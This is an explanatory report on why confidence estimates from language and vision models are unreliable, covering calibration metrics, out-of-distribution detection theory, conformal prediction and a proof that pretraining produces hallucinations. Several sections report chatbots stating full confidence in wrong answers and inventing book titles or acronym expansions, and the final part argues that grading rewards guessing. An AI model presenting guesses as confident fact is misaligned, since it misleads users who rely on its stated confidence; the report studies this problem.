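# Why the uncertainty estimates of large language and vision models are unreliable, and what this does to trust

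## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it is judged

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong, usually as a number that accompanies the output. This report covers three kinds of model. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text piece by piece after training on a very large body of text. A vision model takes an image and returns a label, such as the name of an object or a diagnosis. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together. All three return an answer to almost any input, including inputs they handle badly, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes an early conversation in which ChatGPT said the fastest marine mammal was the peregrine falcon, then the sailfish, then the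 falcon again.

An uncertainty estimate is useful when it changes what someone does with an answer. The simplest policy uses confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the answer is right. The user accepts answers above some threshold, and below it the system abstains, meaning it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, treat this as a safety mechanism for fields like healthcare, where errors can have serious consequences. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, add other uses, such as revising an answer that the supplied documents may not support, asking the user to clarify a vague question, and rechecking a doubtful chain of reasoning.

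The best threshold depends on how much an error costs relative to a check. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much as having a person check one answer. Accepting an answer with confidence $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, and checking it costs 1, so accepting is cheaper when $p > 1 - 1/c$. The threshold is 0.8 if an error costs five times as much as a check, and 0.99 if it costs a hundred times as much. This rule assumes that confidence matches accuracy, so that answers with confidence 0.8, for example, are right 80% of the time.

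### Where the numbers come from

The cheapest source is the model's own output layer. An image classifier gives every possible label a score, the scores sum to 1, and the highest can serve as confidence. A language model does the same for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

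The product of an answer's token probabilities is an awkward measure of confidence. It shrinks as answers get longer, so twenty tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.36. It also covers only one wording of an answer, so the probability of "Paris" leaves out the probability of "It's Paris", which is the same answer. Some methods correct for length. Another method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its finished answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence estimate.

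One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. This method needs only the model's text output, so it works with commercial models that expose nothing else. The stated confidence can be badly wrong. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) show an LLM that stated 100% confidence in its answer to a question about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, but the answer failed a fact check.

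Sampling agreement also works from text. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and measures how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The method needs several runs per question, and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Liang and colleagues give an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed but were wrong, although its internal state was close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

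Other methods read that internal state directly. Researchers train a small classifier (a "probe") to predict whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Density methods use activations to measure how far an input lies from the training examples, and Vashurin and colleagues rate them as good at spotting unfamiliar inputs. Both approaches need access to the model's internals, and density methods also need its training data.

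An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Bayesian methods aim for something similar within one model by treating each parameter as a range of plausible values. Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for large networks, so in practice it is approximated. Conformal prediction uses any available score to build a set of answers that, under stated conditions, contains the right one at a chosen average rate. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

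No family of uncertainty estimation methods works best in every setting. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares methods across tasks and finds that their effectiveness depends on the type of task and on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Two measures of agreement between sampled answers did best overall.

### Measuring an estimate

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Rudner and Toner explain it with a system that checks eye scans for retinal disease. Of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, eight in ten should show disease. The exact chance matters even when the diagnosis stays the same. A doctor would treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, though disease is unlikely in both cases. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

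The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In practice researchers sort $n$ answers into $M$ groups (or "bins") of similar confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect.

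The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster gets the lowest expected score by giving the true probabilities, so statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

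AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking, also called discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

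Each of these metrics depends on deciding which answers are right, which is not simple for free text. Some researchers require an exact match with a reference answer, and others have a second language model judge whether the meaning agrees. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, warn that this choice profoundly affects an experiment's conclusions. The reference answers can also be wrong. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, audited two samples of 50 trivia questions each and found three bad reference answers in one and none in the other. The model had been marked wrong on all three of those questions. The error rate is small, but the errors fall among the answers marked wrong, which is where researchers count confident errors.

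### Two models with 60 right answers

Two models might each answer 60 of the same 100 questions correctly. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Model B assigns 0.99 to its right answers and 0.90 to its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 60 right answers | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.366 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
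| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.324 |

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. However, its confidence cannot be used to flag wrong answers, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. Its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$.

Model B has a gap of 0.01 on its right answers and 0.90 on its wrong ones, so its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.366$. Yet it gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one. A threshold of 0.95 would separate them perfectly, but nobody would guess that threshold from the confidence values alone. In the earlier case, an error counts as a loss of 5, a check counts as a loss of 1, and the threshold is 0.8. A user of Model B then accepts all 100 answers, including 40 errors, for a loss of 200. A user of Model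 A checks everything, for a loss of 100. A user who knew to use 0.95 for Model B would check only its 40 wrong answers, for a loss of 40.

Model A has the lower, and so better, Brier score, even though Model B carries much more information. The score combines the squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group with the spread of right and wrong answers that remains inside the group, $\mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})$. Model A's 0.24 consists entirely of leftover spread, and Model B's 0.324 of miscalibration. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues for this reason that the Brier score is unsuitable as a pure measure of either property.

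"Unreliable" can therefore mean two different failures, which need different repairs. Model B's scores need rescaling. An engineer can use some questions with known answers to learn that 0.99 should be converted to 1 and 0.90 to 0, then apply that conversion to every later output. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 1, and the ECE on these questions falls to zero. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics (2022)* describes this kind of fix, a transform at the end of the system, as fairly easy. It can't help Model A, because Model A's score is constant and any function of a constant is also constant. Model A needs a new signal from repeated sampling, a probe, a second model, or better training.

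Published studies often test how well uncertainty scores rank answers but not whether the scores are calibrated. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 papers test whether uncertainty scores predict correct answers, and 81 of them report only ranking metrics. Those metrics don't show whether answers scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Many of the scores are not probabilities and need a conversion like Model B's before anyone can read them as confidence.

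Reporting ECE alone is no better, because a model can do well on it by giving every input the same confidence. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that, on a finite sample, a forecaster who always gives the uninformative base rate scores at least as well as an honest, informative one under every earlier calibration measure. ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Putting Model B's two groups into one bin from 0.90 to 1.00 lowers its ECE from 0.366 to 0.354, although the model has not changed. The difference here is trivial, but errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel completely. When confidence is on a continuous scale, there are no natural groups, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that the number of examples needed for a good estimate can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number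 of possible inputs. ECE is still the standard measure, and Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, suspects that it is easy, intuitive and good enough for most purposes. Reporting it with AUROC is more informative than reporting it alone.

### Which cases, and what kind of uncertainty

A calibration result always applies to a particular population of cases, as *Evaluating language models as risk scores (2024)* stresses. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two saved versions of a model answer 50% and 70% of questions correctly, and both give every answer a confidence of 0.6. The ECE is 0 when their answers are pooled, but 0.1 when either version is measured separately.

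A well-calibrated model can also become poorly calibrated over time, because the data it receives in use may differ from the data it was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that was trained on data from San Francisco and then encounters snow in a Boston winter. Similarly, a language model might be trained on text that ends in one year and then be asked about events of the next.

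An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a kind of input that the training data did not cover. For example, a zip-code reader might receive a scan with a bug splattered across it. The reader has ten labels, 0 to 9, and its scores must sum to 1, so some digit still gets the highest score. Language models have no fixed list of answers and could in principle answer "I don't know". But when Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional, it gave a title that they could not find anywhere. When they asked about its confidence, it responded with an apology and a second title, a real book by a different author.

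Researchers also divide uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, as with a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, or a question about tomorrow's temperature. More training would not settle either one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training can reduce it. For example, the zip-code reader might be given a clear 7 in a style of handwriting that was rare in its training data. In an example with text, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, and it answered 6 instead of 5.

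The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. The square root of 2 rounded to seven places does end in 6, so a generous reader could find some ambiguity in that question as well, and a sharper scan would turn the smudge into an easy case. The distinction is still useful in practice. A confidence of 0.5 does not by itself show whether the question has two good answers or the model lacks the fact. In the first case, it is sensible to ask the user which answer they want, and in the second, to look the fact up or abstain.

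### Trust and reliance

The effect of an uncertainty estimate depends on the person who reads it. Trust is that person's belief that the model will be right, and reliance is acting on its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance (2026)*, a review of how researchers measure the two, describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a decision people make case by case.

People's trust in a system can differ from how much they use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and the trust they reported differed substantially from how much they used it. Someone with no time to check may follow a system they distrust, and someone who thinks highly of a system may ignore it on a question they can answer themselves.

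People misuse a model when they trust it more than it deserves, and leave a useful one alone when they trust it too little. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when the model's actual trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, something else caused it, such as a polished interface. Trust can also be at the right level by luck. A user who trusts an accurate model because of its attractive design has unwarranted trust, even if it has not yet led to a mistake.

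The same paper links trust to uncertainty through the example of a model that is right only half the time. If users can tell which cases it gets right, they have good reason to trust it on those cases. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues mention calibrated probabilities as one way to achieve this. Model A shows that calibration alone is not enough, because its users learn the overall error rate but nothing about the answer in front of them. Appropriate reliance, as *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* uses the term, requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. For that, the confidence figure must rank answers well, and people must be able to read its scale.

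### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, but not necessarily for others. The main assumption of conformal prediction is that there is no distribution shift. Rudner and Toner point out that this assumption often fails in use, and often without anyone being able to detect it. Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher changes one thing and holds the others fixed, but they establish results only for the models, questions and participants tested. Records from deployed systems show that a failure happens under real conditions, but rarely how often, because uneventful uses leave little trace. *Signals, Evidence, and Context (2026)* also notes that conversation logs leave users' beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Surveys record the beliefs people report, but cannot establish what people do with an answer. *Beyond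 checking* notes that a trust scale is no substitute for an observed decision to rely on an answer.

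## What can be proved about unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j}}$$

If two labels have logits $2a$ and $a$, the confidence in the first is $1/(1+e^{-a})$. It rises from 0.73 at $a = 1$ to 0.99995 at $a = 10$, although the first logit is twice the second in both cases. Anything that scales up the logits therefore raises confidence, even if it adds no evidence for the label. For a large family of networks, moving an input away from the training data has this effect.

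### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks that use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The ReLU consists of two straight pieces and the other layers are linear, so the whole network is piecewise affine. It divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

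Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which traces a straight ray outward from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must at some point enter a region and stay there. From then on the logits are

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ holds the slopes for label $k$ and $a_k$ is a constant. The label with the steepest slope along the ray takes the lead, and the lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its confidence is

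$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_k,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_k}}$$

Every exponent in the sum goes to minus infinity, so the confidence goes to 1.

The proof needs only three conditions. The network must be piecewise affine, but it can include convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling. No two labels may have identical slopes in any region, and Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this. Inputs must be able to grow without limit. The result then holds in almost every direction, except those in which two labels tie for the steepest slope. It does not depend on the network's accuracy or the choice of training data.

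Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant $T$, which delays the effect but doesn't prevent it. With $T = 5$, the two-label example reaches 0.99995 at $a = 50$ instead of $a = 10$. A different architecture, the radial basis function network, can avoid the problem. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits become nearly equal and, with ten labels, each label gets a probability of about 0.1.

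### Bounded inputs and transformers

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly cover images. They tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But after the researchers projected them back into the valid range, on each of the four datasets tested, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence.

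Hein and colleagues also trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the labels when given noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten labels. The training did not help with photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes. Average confidence on them stayed at 0.764. The theorem also still applied to the retrained network, and scaling its inputs by a median factor of 45.3 brought its confidence to 99.9%.

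Changes to the output layer can remove the limit of 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, far from the data, it dominates the original ones. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) fixes the length of the vector of logits at $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a number the designer picks. With $k$ labels, confidence then cannot exceed

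$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-2/\tau}}$$

For ten labels, this cap is 0.45 at $\tau = 1$ but above 0.9999999 at $\tau = 0.1$, where it rules out very little.

The same caution applies to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Many of them normalise their activations just before computing the output. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that this keeps the output within fixed bounds whatever the input. The ReLU argument therefore fails, because it needs logits that grow without limit as the input is scaled up. Text can't be scaled up in this way either, because every input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. However, a token whose logit is 21 higher than those of 100,000 other tokens already has a probability above 0.9999, and the bounds can easily be wide enough to allow that gap. The proof therefore doesn't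 show whether a language model is overconfident on unfamiliar text, and only experiments can settle that.

### Unsure of the label, or outside the training data

An input can get a confident wrong label without being far from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It learns features that separate cats from dogs, but not necessarily those that separate animals from airplanes. If an airplane shares some of the features that mark dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a dog. The opposite mistake occurs when a familiar kind of photograph gets low confidence because it shows two objects and two labels fit. Confidence measures how certain the classifier is about which known label applies, not how likely it is that none does.

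Density methods, which measure distance in the network's internal features, have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used such a distance to pick out photographs of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to chance, because training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

Li and colleagues also argue against relying on epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that ensembles and Bayesian methods try to isolate. With unlimited training data, the range of plausible parameters shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, yet a classifier trained only on cats and dogs still cannot label an airplane correctly. This argument assumes that enough data determines the parameters. The paper demonstrates it with a single linear layer on fixed features, where that assumption is easiest to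 meet. Whole networks can agree on all the training data and differ elsewhere, so it is less certain that epistemic uncertainty would vanish for a large ensemble of them.

### Modelling the inputs

If an unfamiliar input cannot be detected from a classifier's confidence, a second, generative model can be trained on the inputs alone. This model estimates the density $p(x)$, roughly how common inputs like $x$ are in the training data, and the system can refuse any input whose estimated density is low.

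In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones, the reverse of what they expected. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes its density exactly, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They then measured the density it gave to new CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 scored 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN 2.389, where a lower value means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension makes a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as dense as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model showed the same reversal, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density.

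Part of the explanation is that, in many dimensions, the region where density is highest can contain almost none of the samples. A bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but almost all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ standard deviations from it. A point at the centre would be a very strange sample despite having the highest density. This suggests testing for typicality by flagging inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is low.

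Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that neither test is reliable even when the density estimate is exact, because density depends on how one records the data. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. Recording $z = x^4$ instead loses no information, since the fourth root recovers $x$. But the density of $z$ is $1/(2x^2)$, which is about 0.6 when $x$ is 0.9 and 50 when $x$ is 0.1, so 0.9 now looks like the anomaly. Recording $x^2$ makes the density equal everywhere. Treating pixels as a more sensible way to record an image than some contrived alternative means assuming which differences matter, and Le Lan and Dinh conclude that people should state such assumptions openly.

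A better density model can even be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density for familiar inputs is the same at $-2$ and $2$, although an unfamiliar input is far more likely to be near 2. Ranking inputs as more suspicious when this density is lower gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model with its peak far to the left ranks larger numbers as more suspicious, which is the best possible order here, and gives 0.92. A detector needs the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, whose numerator depends on data that nobody has collected.

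*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several of the many repairs researchers have proposed, including likelihood ratios and corrections for image complexity. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model, a newer kind of generative model, still rated house numbers as more likely when it worked on pixels. They then modelled the features that a pretrained network extracts from each image. The average AUROC over four test sets was 93% with features from DINOv2, a network trained on a very large image collection, but 64% with features from another network, MAE. Density can work well as a detector, but apparently only when the features already separate the things that matter.

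### When detection is possible at all

These failures could be specific to particular methods. Learning theory can address whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, a longer version of a 2022 conference paper) defines detection as learnable if one algorithm gets ever closer to the best available rule as its training set grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

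Detection of unfamiliar inputs is not learnable without restrictions on the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If both sources can produce the same input, the best way to treat it depends on how often each one supplies it, and the training data come only from the familiar source. Fang and colleagues prove that even when the sources do not overlap, detection remains unlearnable for many standard classes of model, including some for which ordinary classification is learnable.

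For the fully connected networks studied, detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. The theorems also require a model flexible enough to represent almost any division of those images into familiar and unfamiliar. A more practical assumption is that there are finitely many familiar sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, a single rule comes close to the best result on that source and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it.

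Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two standards of learnability. The weaker one requires an algorithm to find a good rule eventually, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need. The stricter one requires that number to be fixed in advance.

| Assumption about the two sources | Weaker standard | Stricter standard |
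|---|---|---|
| They never produce the same input | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap of more than some known distance separates them | Learnable | Learnable if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and one source has a smooth density | Learnable | Learnable if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region with a well-defined density | Learnable | Not learnable |

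As an example of the second row, suppose unfamiliar inputs always lie more than 1 unit from familiar ones. An algorithm can then accept everything within 1 unit of a training example and reject the rest. With training examples at 0 and 3, it accepts the numbers from $-1$ to 1 and from 2 to 4. It never accepts an unfamiliar input. It may wrongly reject a familiar one at 1.5, but more training examples would correct this. Without a guaranteed gap, any finite set of examples is consistent with unfamiliar inputs lying between them.

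Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful structure of this kind. That is plausible when the task is to tell house numbers from animals, but harder to assume when it is to tell a rare disease from a common one that looks much like it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not try to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and only limits how often its set of answers misses the right one. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, takes a finished model and works as follows for an error rate of 10%:

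1. Set aside 99 cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold, since $(99+1) \times 0.9 = 90$.
4. For a new case, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a scan with probabilities of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.20 for bronchitis and 0.10 for no disease, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

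If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It ranks in the first 90 with probability 0.9, and when it does, the set contains the right label. The proof's formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the 100 cases carries no information. The result holds however poor the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets.

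This guarantee averages over possible calibration sets and over the people or images to which the system applies. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also differ between groups. If it is 95% on four fifths of cases and 70% on the rest, the total is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$. The guarantee holds, but patients in the smaller group get a wrong set three times as often as the stated 10%. An engineer who knows the groups can calibrate each one separately. At a 10% error rate, this takes at least nine calibration cases per group, and it does not help groups that nobody has defined.

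Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. With the same numbers, if the harder group grows from a fifth of cases to half, coverage falls to $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 0.825$. The model and the threshold have not changed, and the sets look the same as before.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore average coverage by weighting each calibration case according to how much more or less common its kind has become. Here each easy case gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and each hard case $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, which raises the threshold. The guarantee is exact only if the engineer knows these ratios, and in practice they usually have to be estimated. The relation between inputs and right answers must also stay the same, and every kind of input met in use must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. A kind that had no chance of appearing would need an infinite weight, so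 the method gives no protection against the unfamiliar inputs described at the start of this section.

### Guarantees for language models

For open-ended questions, conformal methods usually sample several answers from the language model and filter them. If none of the samples is right, no threshold can put the right answer in the set. A set is also awkward for someone who wants one answer. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, follow a line of work in which the system gives one answer or abstains, and the engineer limits the error rate among the answers it gives.

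Their method tries different thresholds on a calibration set. For a target error rate of 15%, each accepted wrong answer adds 0.85 to a running total and each accepted right answer subtracts 0.15, so about six right answers offset one wrong one. A threshold qualifies if the average, plus a small safety margin, is zero or less at that threshold and at every stricter one. The system uses the most lenient threshold that qualifies. The method checks the stricter thresholds too because a stricter threshold can remove right answers as well as wrong ones, so it does not always lower the error rate. For the same reason, the usual conformal proof for a finite calibration set does not apply, and Lin and Dong claim to control the error rate only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

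The tests used two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the system accepted 46.2% of its answers, and on average 14.3% of those were wrong. On MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, it accepted 58.7%, of which 13.8% were wrong. A more cautious method based on a statistical upper bound accepted about 6 and 7 percentage points fewer answers, respectively.

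These results meet the target on average, but only by discarding around half the answers. Of 1,000 medical questions, the system would answer 587 and get about 81 wrong, with nothing to show which ones. How many answers it can keep depends on how well the confidence score ranks them. Model A from the previous section, which gives every answer the same confidence, would have to abstain on everything. The method also requires exchangeability, so a threshold set on exam questions is not guaranteed to meet the target on questions that patients type in.

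## What can be proved about guessing in language models

Conformal methods make a language model abstain by adding a filter after training. Without a filter, models often answer questions they have no basis for answering. In November 2025 a research team asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

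Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this example to introduce two arguments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article that builds on their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that the first stage of training leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. They also argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing, so later training does not remove it. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

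### From writing answers to judging them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This stage, pretraining, produces a base model, whose probabilities approximate how often each text occurs. The proof concerns base models, before post-training turns them into assistants.

Kalai and colleagues consider a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. The base model gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to errors.

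The next step uses the model as a classifier that judges whether a text is valid. Half of the test cases are valid texts from $p$, and the other half are errors, each equally likely to appear. The classifier accepts a text if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of test cases it gets wrong is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, short for "is it valid". Theorem 1 then states that

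$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, then the last term is $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, the gap between the total probability that the model gives those texts and their share of the training text.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof treats them separately:

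1. It may accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The model's error rate therefore rises by at least twice as much as the classifier's.
2. It may reject valid texts. If these make up a share $q$ of the training text, they make up $q/2$ of the test. The model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least $q - \delta$. Valid texts can take up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The remainder falls on errors.

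For questions and answers instead of free-standing texts, the ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose people ask a model for birthdays it has never seen, and the training text always answers such questions with a date. The model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date and is wrong on half the test, and $\delta$ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

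Generating valid text is therefore at least about as hard as recognising it. A model rarely misspells words because it can learn to recognise correct spelling, but no pattern distinguishes a stranger's real birthday from the other 364 dates.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Kalai and colleagues describe a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration. They argue that pretraining should produce it, because otherwise there would be an easy way to improve the model. Multiply the probability of every text in $\mathcal{T}$ by a factor $s$ and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, changes by

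$$\log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{T})\bigr) - p(\mathcal{T})\log s$$

The slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$, whose size is $\delta$. If these texts have a total probability of 0.7 under the model and 0.6 in the training text, slightly shrinking the model's probabilities for them lowers the loss. Training should continue until the gap has nearly closed.

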